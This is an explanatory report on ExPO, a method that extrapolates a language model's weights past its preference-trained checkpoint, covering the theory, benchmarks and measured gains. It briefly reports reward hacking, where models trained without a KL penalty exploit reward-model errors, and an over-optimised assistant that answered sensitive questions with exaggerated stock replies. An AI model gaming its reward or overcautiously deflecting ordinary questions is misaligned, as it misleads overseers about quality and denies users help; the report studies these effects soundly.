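# Extrapolating a language model's weights past its aligned checkpoint

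## Checkpoints, preference training and arithmetic on weights

Weight extrapolation changes a trained language model by arithmetic on its weights alone. A developer subtracts a copy of the model saved before a stage of training from one saved after it, then moves the later copy further along the same straight line. If the training improved the model, going somewhat further in the same direction may improve it more, though nothing in the mathematics of neural networks guarantees this. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated the idea for models trained on preferences in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, and named their method ExPO, for model extrapolation.

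### From pretraining to an aligned checkpoint

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers. The finished models that Zheng and colleagues extrapolated have between 1.8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists 380 public checkpoints and describes development as a sequence of stages, "each starting from the checkpoint produced by the previous one".

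Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token of web pages, code and scientific papers. Four of the K2-Horizon models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example answers. Preference training then uses comparisons between answers, which are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

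The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in three phases. SFT is the first. In the second, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the one they prefer, and a separate reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones come out higher. The usual assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, r the reward and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the third phase, reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

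E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x) )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and E is an average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and is zero when the two agree. Its coefficient β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the model close to its start, and a small one lets it go further in pursuit of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging at all: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

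Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, optimizes this objective without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The ratio of the new probability to the old therefore determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts that ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

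The choice of β matters a good deal. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes adjusting β during training, includes runs of ordinary DPO on one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the trained model's length-corrected win rate was 19.2% with β = 0.01 and 6.6% with β = 0.80. By this measure, a strong penalty (a high β) can keep a model well below the score that the same data would support, which is one reason to suspect that some aligned models still have room to improve.

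The order of the training stages has become less fixed since 2023. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the typical sequence for reasoning models as SFT, an optional round of DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open eight-stage recipe that starts with SFT and ends with RLHF, which it uses for open-ended qualities that no program can check. The largest K2-Horizon model goes through its final round of SFT after reinforcement learning. Because the order varies, this report uses fixed names for the checkpoints before and after alignment training. The starting checkpoint, θ0, is the weights from which alignment training began, usually those of an SFT model rather than the raw pretrained one. The aligned checkpoint, θ1, is the weights after preference training or reinforcement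 learning that began at θ0.

### Positions on the line

The weight difference Δθ is θ1 − θ0, computed parameter by parameter, and its direction is the extrapolation direction. Every model on the straight line through the two checkpoints has weights θ0 + γΔθ, where γ is the total multiple. Values of γ between 0 and 1 give interpolation, and values above 1 give extrapolation. The extrapolation strength α is measured from the aligned checkpoint rather than from θ0, so γ = 1 + α. This report uses α throughout and subtracts 1 from the figures in papers that measure from θ0.

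| γ | α | Model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | half of Δθ behind the starting checkpoint |
| 0 | −1 | starting checkpoint θ0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | the average of the two checkpoints |
| 1 | 0 | aligned checkpoint θ1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | half of Δθ past the aligned checkpoint |

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, derive the same line by treating the trained model as a blend of an unknown, stronger model, with share λ, and the starting model, with share 1 − λ. Solving for the stronger model places it at α = 1/λ − 1, so a λ of 0.8 means α = 0.25. The algebra gives weights for any chosen λ, but only an experiment can show whether they make a better model.

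### Why arithmetic on weights works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a useless one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) showed when averaging works. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same random weights, gave each copy the images in a different order, and measured the error at 30 points along the line between the trained copies. For every network but the smallest, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. The error barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends, and two models with a barrier near zero are linearly mode connected. When the copies shared the first part of training before separating, the barrier disappeared after 3% of training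 for ResNet-20, a small network, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

Fine-tuned models share far more than 3% of their training history, since they start from the same pretrained weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, generally found no barrier between two models fine-tuned separately from one pretrained network, but clear barriers between models trained from random weights. They describe the fine-tuned pair as lying in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low along straight lines. Their formal definition also requires the loss to rise once a line through two points in the basin extends past its edge. The basin explanation for why averaging works therefore also predicts that extrapolation will fail at some distance, but it doesn't specify that distance. Both studies used image classifiers, so applying the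 basin idea to language models requires separate evidence.

Practical uses followed in 2022. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images to text, with different training settings. The best single version classified 80.38% of ImageNet test images correctly. They then averaged the weights of selected versions, adding each one only if accuracy on held-out images did not drop. The averaged model scored 81.03% and took no more compute to run than a single version. A plain average of all 72 scored 79.97%, slightly below the best single version. High learning rates are a likely cause in such cases, because they can move a model into a different basin.

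Averaging models' weights gives a model that lies between them. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) went outside that range in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted a model's pretrained weights from its fine-tuned weights, called the result a task vector, and scaled, added and subtracted such vectors. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the task vector from the pretrained model reduced its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just its size. On the line in the table above, subtraction corresponds to a negative γ, which Ilharco and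 colleagues also call extrapolation, while ExPO extrapolates past the aligned checkpoint at the other end.

They also found that the direction of a task vector settles early in fine-tuning, which suggests that the change in weights partway through training already points roughly toward the fully trained model. All their experiments combined models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, with the scaling factor chosen on held-out data, so the results don't justify mixing unrelated models or taking steps of arbitrary length. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) attribute the arithmetic's success to what they call weight disentanglement, in which different directions in weight space govern the model's behaviour on different tasks, with little interference.

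This kind of arithmetic is now common practice. For most of its models, the K2-Horizon team averaged the last pretraining checkpoints instead of using the usual learning rate decay. For the largest model, it trained five specialists by reinforcement learning and merged their weights in a few minutes. For the smallest, it merged specialists by task arithmetic. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a training pipeline that alternates DPO, reinforcement learning and SFT with repeated checkpoint averaging.

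### Measuring preference

Whether a point beyond B is "better" depends on how it is measured. The easiest measure is a reward model's mean score for answers to a fixed set of prompts. Zheng and colleagues chose α this way, using 1,000 prompts. Reward has no natural zero or unit, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a score of 6 from one reward model is not comparable to a 6 from another.

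AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a large language model as the judge instead of human voters. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the mean of these probabilities, so the baseline would score 50% against itself.

Long answers inflate raw win rates. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates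 how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same two prompts. Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction does not adjust for aspects of style other than length.

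MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 multi-turn questions. A judge model rates the replies from 1 to 10, and the score is the average over all turns (*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, 2026).

MT-Bench dates from 2023 and the length-controlled win rate from 2024, and the field has partly moved on from both. Arena-Hard came next, with 500 harder prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, and now has a second version. Developers of new models often put other tests first. *K2-Horizon*, for example, compares its largest model with rivals mainly on coding and on agentic tasks, which the model carries out with tools. Researchers who study preference training still rely on the older pair, partly because they lack a stable successor. *LSC-DPO*, from October 2026, kept AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench as its main tests because OpenAI had retired the judge model used for earlier Arena-Hard results.

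In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) address the problem of judges becoming unavailable with software that runs all these benchmarks with interchangeable judges, including open ones that nobody can withdraw. They also compared judges with individual human votes on 20 strong recent models. The judges they prompted scored between 0.11 and 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers scored only 0.2 when they re-annotated 200 instructions by hand, so much of the disagreement comes from the votes themselves. Under these conditions, a gap of a point or two between strong models means little.

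With a different judge, preference training can even appear to make a model worse. *LSC-DPO* reports a new test of publicly released Llama 3 checkpoints on the first version of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The SFT model scored 26.4% and its DPO-trained successor 16.3%. All seven other preference-training methods also scored below the SFT model, although they had beaten it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The argument for going beyond B assumes that B is better than A, and for these checkpoints that depends on the benchmark and judge.

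## The extrapolation step and the argument that it should help

From the checkpoints θ0 and θ1, ExPO computes a third set of weights:

θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0) = θ1 + αΔθ

A script of a few lines can do this. It subtracts each weight in θ0 from the matching weight in θ1, multiplies the difference by α, adds the product to the weight in θ1, and saves the result as an ordinary model. With α = 0.5 and three invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

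| θ0 | θ1 | Δθ | αΔθ | θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.206 |
| −0.500 | −0.506 | −0.006 | −0.003 | −0.509 |
| 0.310 | 0.310 | 0 | 0 | 0.310 |

Extrapolation moves two of the weights further in the direction that training moved them, by half the size of the original change. The weight of 0.310 stays the same because training didn't change it.

The formula came from reversing weight averaging. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the first version of the ExPO paper, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) mixed the weights of SFT models with those of their DPO or RLHF successors and found that the mixtures usually scored between the two. They then supposed that an aligned model is such a mixture, an idea that also underlies Lin and colleagues' later derivation. If θ1 is the midpoint between the SFT model and an unknown better model, the better model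 lies at α = 1. Zheng and colleagues used calculus to argue that such a model exists.

Running θ2 takes the same compute as running θ1, since it has the same number of weights and uses the same software. Some other methods improve answers by blending the token predictions of several models during generation. They have to run every model involved, and Zheng and colleagues note that the usual high-speed inference software doesn't typically support them. ExPO's extra compute goes into choosing α, because each candidate model has to answer a set of prompts before a reward model can score it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, one 24 GB graphics card is enough for this search but far too little for training.

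The method also requires access to θ0, the SFT checkpoint. The developers of Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen had published the final checkpoints but not the SFT checkpoints, so Zheng and colleagues could not test those models. They used twelve others for which both checkpoints were public.

### How far alignment training moves the weights

The argument from calculus holds for small moves, so the length of Δθ matters. Zheng and colleagues measured it for zephyr-7b, a model built on Mistral 7B, using the Frobenius distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching weights. The distance was 0.9882 from the pretrained model to the SFT model and 0.0357 from the SFT model to the DPO model, about 28 times shorter. In the published version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues take such small changes as a sign that alignment training adds no new knowledge to a model.

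Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They counted the weights that training had left unchanged in published models, treating two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. After preference training or reinforcement learning, between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. For Tulu 3 after DPO, the figure was 81.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. The weights changed by preference training or reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all layers. Because extrapolation moves each weight by α times its change in training, it alters the same minority of weights, apart from those whose changes were too small to be counted.

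The two groups explain the small changes differently. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues attributed them to the KL penalty and similar terms. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the penalty had little effect on how many weights changed. A Llama 3 model trained with SimPO, a method without a KL penalty, left 86.5% of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small changes to the training data instead, because a model that learns from answers much like its own has little to change. The number of changed weights and the length of Δθ are different measures, so both explanations may be partly right. But if Mukherjee and colleagues are right about the main cause, Δθ may be small even for models trained without a penalty.

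A short move in weights can still have a large effect on behaviour. The DPO step for zephyr-7b moved the weights only 1/28 as far as the SFT step, yet it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.7% to 17.3%. The calculus argument requires the slope of the score to stay nearly constant over the move. The distance between weights doesn't measure this, so the short distances make the argument plausible but don't prove it.

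### The first-order argument

Let Ω(θ) be a number that measures how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a curve with its tangent at one point, so it is accurate near that point and usually gets worse further away. The gradient ∇Ω(θ0) lists the slope of Ω at θ0 with respect to each weight. Its dot product with the weight difference, ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ, is the slope at θ0 along the line from θ0 to θ1. The 2025 version of the argument starts from θ0 and runs as follows.

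1. For any total multiple γ that keeps the move small, Ω(θ0 + γΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ0) + γ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ.
2. At γ = 1 this gives the aligned checkpoint: Ω(θ1) ≈ Ω(θ0) + ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ.
3. Training improved the model, so Ω(θ1) > Ω(θ0), and therefore ∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ > 0.
4. At γ = 1 + α it gives the extrapolated model: Ω(θ2) ≈ Ω(θ0) + (1 + α)∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ.
5. Subtracting line 2 from line 4 leaves Ω(θ2) − Ω(θ1) ≈ α∇Ω(θ0)·Δθ, which is positive for any α above zero.

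In 2024, Zheng and colleagues had drawn the tangent at θ1 instead:

Ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ1) + α∇Ω(θ1)·Δθ

This version covers a shorter distance, from θ1 to θ2, so its approximation should be better for modest α. But it requires a positive slope at θ1, which they assumed because Ω rises all the way from θ0 to θ1 during training. Starting from θ0 removes that assumption, because line 3 requires only that θ1 beats θ0, which a benchmark can check. However, the tangent at θ0 then has to stay accurate over the whole distance to θ2. If the curve flattens along the way, line 5 can predict a gain where there is none, so the slope at θ1 still affects whether the "≈" holds.

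Zheng and colleagues also describe the step as a "global gradient update". Training makes many small updates, each in a direction estimated from a batch of examples, and Δθ is their sum. ExPO takes one more long step in the direction of that sum. This can help only if the sum points toward what people prefer. If training has also taught the model other habits, such as writing longer answers, the step strengthens those too.

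A similar argument appeared before ExPO, for output probabilities rather than weights. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. A small change should produce this relationship because KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in proportion to the change. Reward should grow this way because nobody had optimised the initial model for it, so there was no reason to expect that model to be at a peak. This reasoning is sound for θ0 but doesn't carry over to θ1, because training has pushed θ1 toward a peak.

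### Scores between the two checkpoints

Zheng and colleagues tested models along the line between the SFT and aligned checkpoints, with γ from 0 to 1. The models answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and two reward models scored the answers. Reward rose steadily from the SFT checkpoint to the aligned one.

The steady rise in score between the checkpoints rules out, for this pair, one way the argument could fail. A score can peak between θ0 and θ1 and then fall, yet still end higher than it began. Line 3 would then hold, but a step past θ1 would lower the score further. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found no gain from extrapolation with pairs in which neither model had clearly been trained from the other, such as two releases of Google's Gemma 7B chat model, and they suspected such a peak was the reason. The steady rise is not direct evidence about what happens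 when γ is above 1.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 7B by reinforcement learning, merged the results of separate runs, and then moved the merged model back along the line toward its SFT checkpoint. Reward was concave in γ, so each further step away from the SFT model added less than the one before, while the KL divergence grew almost in proportion to γ. Their theory treats a model's outputs as linear in its weights. They defend this assumption by pointing out that fine-tuning moves the weights very little, but acknowledge that other researchers have found limits to it. Whether or not the assumption holds, the measured reward was concave. The slope of such a curve is steepest at θ0, so a tangent drawn there overstates the reward beyond θ1.

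Ramé and colleagues also extrapolated past the merged model, as far as α = 1, and recovered part of the high-reward region that plain averages of their models didn't reach. This is weak evidence for ExPO because averaging had already shortened the weight difference. The weight differences from their separate runs were nearly at right angles to each other, and the average of two such vectors of equal length is only 0.71 times as long as either. An α of about 0.41 only restores the original length, so part of the improvement they measured may have come from undoing the shortening.

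### A worked curve

Suppose the score along the line is 3 + 2γ − 0.5γ², which is 3 at the starting checkpoint θ0 and 4.5 at the aligned checkpoint θ1. Its slope is 2 − γ, which is 2 at θ0, 1 at θ1 and zero at γ = 2. The table compares this score with the two tangents.

| α | γ | Score | Tangent at θ0 | Tangent at θ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.875 | 6 | 5 |
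| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7.5 |

The score peaks at 5, when α = 1. At α = 2 it is back to 4.5, so the whole gain from extrapolating is lost, and at α = 3 the model is no better than the starting checkpoint. Both tangents keep rising, so a developer cannot use either to decide where to stop. They imply only that a small enough step will help, provided that the slope at θ1 is positive. Half of the best step brings three-quarters of the available gain here, because the curve is flat near its peak. Doubling the best step brings none, which is a reason to choose a shorter step when the peak's location is uncertain.

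Real models can behave this way. For a DPO model trained on a fifth of the usual data, Zheng and colleagues found that α = 2 clearly improved on the aligned checkpoint, but α = 4 fell below it.

The curve 3 + 3γ − 1.5γ² also starts at 3, reaches 4.5 at θ1 and rises all the way between them, so it passes the interpolation test too. But its slope, 3 − 3γ, is zero at θ1. With α = 0.5 the score drops to 4.125, and with α = 1 it is back to 3. This curve represents a fully optimised model, for which θ1 is already the best point on the line and every step past it lowers the score.

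The halfway model can help tell these cases apart. At γ = 0.5, the curve that peaks at α = 1 has made 58% of its gain from θ0 to θ1, and the curve that peaks at θ1 has made 75%. For any parabola that rises overall from θ0 to θ1, the slope at θ1 is positive exactly when the halfway model has made less than three-quarters of the gain. Real reward curves need not be parabolas, and noise in the scores may hide a difference of this size. A halfway score below three-quarters of the gain is therefore a reason to try extrapolation, but only scores measured past θ1 can show whether it helps. The benchmark gains in the next section are stronger evidence than this calculation.

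### Fully optimised for what

Whether an aligned model has room to improve depends on the objective. Training with a KL penalty maximises reward minus the penalty. Suppose the penalty at each point on the first curve above is 0.5γ². Training then maximises 3 + 2γ − γ², which peaks at γ = 1, so θ1 is the best model on the line by the training objective. Reward alone still has a slope of 1 at θ1 and keeps rising until α = 1.

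The same holds more generally. The combined objective has zero slope at its peak, so the reward and the penalty have equal slopes there. Since the penalty grows as the model moves away from θ0, the reward is still growing too. A developer who has trained to convergence can therefore still increase the reward by extrapolating, though this moves the model further from its starting point. Extrapolating the weights only approximates the effect of a weaker penalty, whereas extrapolating the output probabilities reproduces it exactly.

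In 2024, Zheng and colleagues gave two reasons to expect room for improvement, the KL penalty and the sparse reward signal. Training can't follow the slope of Ω directly, because the model receives preferences only as labels or scores on pieces of text, which leave out much of the information.

The training runs in *WARP* show that the penalty limits reward. With the SFT model as the fixed reference, reward levelled off at about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and at about −0.46 when β was 0.01. With no penalty, reward rose very fast, but the KL divergence exploded within a few training steps. Ramé and colleagues attribute the rise largely to reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model. Reward could therefore increase beyond the penalised optimum, but some of the increase did not reflect better outputs.

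How to read Ω matters because the argument is about human preference, while the interpolation test measured reward model scores, and the two can diverge as scores rise. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a check for this divergence. The researchers split their comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to train the language model and the other to grade it. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the grading model's score fell behind, with a flatter slope, while the other model's score was still clearly rising.

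Preference also combines several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the same project, the researchers judged one 52-billion-parameter model to be over-optimised for harmlessness and probably under-optimised for helpfulness. Some of their models from that period answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to see a therapist. ExPO uses a single α for the whole model, so if extrapolation made such a model more helpful, it could also make those replies more frequent. An average score over ordinary prompts might show only the improvement.

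## Measured gains on partly trained and finished models

If reward flattens as training goes on, extrapolation should help most when training stops early. Zheng and colleagues tested this with DPO runs of different lengths from one starting checkpoint. They also extrapolated twelve finished models released by other developers, and a set of models trained with seven other algorithms. They measured the results for the DPO runs and the twelve released models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The reward model they used to choose α was not used to train the twelve released models or label their data, so those models could not have learned its errors during training.

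### Stopping training early

The DPO runs started from zephyr-7b-sft, a 7-billion-parameter model from a public set of training recipes by the company Hugging Face. The training data were about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, labeled with GPT-4's preferences. One pass through the data takes 478 steps at 128 pairs per step. Zheng and colleagues compared this full run with runs of 10%, 20% and 40% of its length, or about 48, 96 and 191 steps. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in percent.

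| Share of 478 steps | Raw, before ExPO | Raw, after | Length-controlled, before | Length-controlled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 12.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The 20% run gained the most from extrapolation. Training had raised its length-controlled win rate from the SFT model's 8.7% to 12.9%, and extrapolation added another 8.4 points, putting it above the full run's 17.3% without extrapolation. The 2024 version of the paper also includes a run on 5% of the data, or about 24 steps. Training raised that run's score only to 9.1%, but extrapolation took it to 14.7%. The direction of Δθ was evidently useful well before the model had improved much. The best α fell from 8 at 10% of the steps to 0.3 for the full run.

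Training the 20% run took 2.5 GPU-hours. The search for α took roughly another half a GPU-hour, with five trials of about five minutes each on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The total of 3 GPU-hours is a quarter of the 12 that full training took, but it excludes the compute needed to find out that 20% was a good place to stop. A developer who had stopped at 40% would have done twice as much training and ended with 16.6%, slightly below the full run without extrapolation.

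As training gets longer, the extrapolated scores rise from 16.3% to 21.3%, drop to 16.6% at 40% of the steps, and recover to 20.2% for the full run. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained for 40% of the steps had begun to learn shortcuts from its data, especially that longer answers are preferred. This could explain the drop but not the recovery, since the full run included that data too. They report one training run of each length, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

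Longer answers also account for some of the raw gains. The 20% run's length-controlled win rate was higher than its raw win rate before extrapolation, which usually means that a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, but lower afterwards. The 10% run gained 12.0 points in raw win rate but only about half as much with the length correction. The 20% run gained 14.2 points raw and 8.4 with the correction, so most of its improvement did not come from longer answers.

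ExPO had an advantage in this comparison because choosing α used 1,000 UltraFeedback prompts that the original models had never seen. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained each original model further on those prompts, this time with their preference labels, and compared mean reward scores on the same prompts.

| Share of full run | Original reward | After further training | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|---|
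| 10% | 3.59 | 3.73 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 4.46 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.33 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.64 | 5.81 |

Further training added at most 0.14 in these runs, far less than ExPO added to the short ones. It's a fairly weak control, though, because 1,000 pairs allow only about eight steps at the usual batch size, too few to be expected to match a move of several times Δθ. The ExPO column also shows the best result from several α values, chosen on the same prompts used for the comparison. The AlpacaEval scores are better evidence because they weren't used to choose α.

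### Twelve released models

A developer who can train a model to completion has less reason to stop early, so the more practical test is whether ExPO improves finished models. Zheng and colleagues selected twelve popular models with documented training. Five were trained with offline DPO, which uses a fixed set of comparisons. Two were trained with iterative DPO, which alternates between training and collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers. The other five were trained with RLHF, which is online because it scores new answers during training.

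The table shows length-controlled win rates before and after ExPO, followed by the gains on all three measures. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the result of subtracting the figures shown.

| Model | Training | Before | After | Length-controlled gain | Raw gain | MT-Bench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | offline DPO | 10.0 | 13.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
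| zephyr-7b-beta | offline DPO | 13.2 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| tulu2-7b | offline DPO | 10.2 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| tulu2-13b | offline DPO | 15.5 | 17.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| tulu2-70b | offline DPO | 21.2 | 25.7 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| snorkel-7b | iterative DPO | 24.0 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| llama3-8b-iter | iterative DPO | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| starling-7b-alpha | online RLHF | 18.3 | 19.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.09 |
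| starling-7b-beta | online RLHF | 25.8 | 26.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| internlm2-1.8b | online RLHF | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| internlm2-7b | online RLHF | 18.3 | 22.7 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 0.08 |
| internlm2-20b | online RLHF | 24.9 | 27.2 | 2.4 | 10.1 | 0.13 |

Every model improved on every measure, but often by very little. Length-controlled gains ranged from 0.3 points for internlm2-1.8b to 4.5 for tulu2-70b and averaged 2.1. The average raw gain was 4.4, so the length correction removes about half of it. The two measures differed most for internlm2-20b, which had the largest raw gain, from 36.1% to 46.2%, but a length-controlled gain of only 2.4 points.

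Gains averaged 2.5 points for offline DPO, 2.1 for iterative DPO and 1.8 for online RLHF, but the groups are too small and their results too varied to show that one kind of training leaves more room for improvement. There is no clear pattern by model size either. Gains increase with size in the Allen Institute for AI's tulu2 family, but among the Shanghai AI Laboratory's internlm2 models, the middle-sized model gained most.

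The differences between model sizes give a sense of how large these gains are. Moving from tulu2-13b to tulu2-70b adds 5.7 points without extrapolation, and extrapolating the 13-billion-parameter model adds 2.1. ExPO closes a larger share of the gap for internlm2-7b, gaining 4.4 of the 6.6 points that separate it from the 20-billion-parameter version.

Changing the training method can produce larger gains than ExPO, but it requires a new training run, which ExPO does not. *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a different shape for the reward function in preference training, reports length-controlled win rates of 22.0% for DPO and 33.0% for its own method on one Mistral 7B model. On a Llama 3 8B model, the rates were 39.2% and 45.4%. Both improvements exceed the largest ExPO gain on any of the twelve released models.

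Zheng and colleagues (2024) also plotted the rewards for each of the twelve models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. The whole distribution generally shifted upward after extrapolation, so the higher averages did not come from a few greatly improved answers. They also reported slightly higher overall scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, although some individual abilities declined.

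### A corrected MT-Bench score

The 2024 paper's introduction reported a largest MT-Bench gain of 0.66 points. This came from internlm2-7b, whose score appeared to rise from 7.14 to 7.80. The published version lists the score before extrapolation as 7.72 and still has 7.80 after it, so the gain is 0.08, as in the table above. The largest gain is therefore 0.37, for llama3-8b-iter, which rose from 8.08 to 8.45.

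After this correction, eight of the twelve MT-Bench gains are below 0.1. With 80 two-turn questions, an average gain of 0.02 is about three points across 160 ratings, which a judge could produce by rating three replies one point higher. MT-Bench therefore provides useful evidence of improvement for perhaps three models, llama3-8b-iter and the two larger tulu2 models, and little evidence about the others. The correction doesn't affect the AlpacaEval results.

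### Seven other training algorithms

Most of the models so far were trained with DPO or a close relative, so the gains might depend on that method. The published version therefore adds models that a Princeton University research group trained with seven other algorithms. The group used each algorithm to train one model from a Mistral 7B SFT checkpoint and another from a Llama 3 8B SFT checkpoint. Models within each family share the same θ0, which makes them easier to compare than releases from unrelated developers.

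The seven algorithms differ in the comparison they make during training and in whether that comparison uses the starting model's probabilities.

| Algorithm | What training rewards | Uses the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) | higher average token probability for better-ranked answers | no |
| SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration) | a minimum margin between the log probabilities of preferred and rejected answers | no |
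| IPO (identity preference optimization) | a gap of a set size between the two answers, with a squared penalty for missing it | yes |
| CPO (contrastive preference optimization) | a DPO-style comparison, plus imitation of the preferred answer | no |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) | good answers over bad ones, with a label on each answer rather than on pairs | yes |
| R-DPO (regularized DPO) | the DPO comparison with a correction for length | yes |
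| SimPO (simple preference optimization) | higher average log probability per token, by a margin | no |

ExPO generally improved these models too, but the KTO model built on Mistral showed no gain. This one failure is not enough evidence that KTO produces worse extrapolation directions, especially since the KTO model built on Llama 3 started from a different checkpoint and behaved differently.

Some algorithms, such as SimPO, don't use the starting model. If models trained this way still improve when extrapolated, a KL penalty can't be the only reason that training leaves room for improvement. A short training run or a low learning rate could have the same effect.

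The choice of judge could matter more for this group than for the others, because preference-trained Llama 3 models scored below their SFT checkpoint in the *LSC-DPO* retest.

### How large the gains are against the noise

Neither version of the ExPO paper reports error bars, repeated training runs or human ratings. For AlpacaEval, each model answered the instructions once, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed of 42. The fixed seed makes a run reproducible, but a single run can't show how much the result would change with a different seed.

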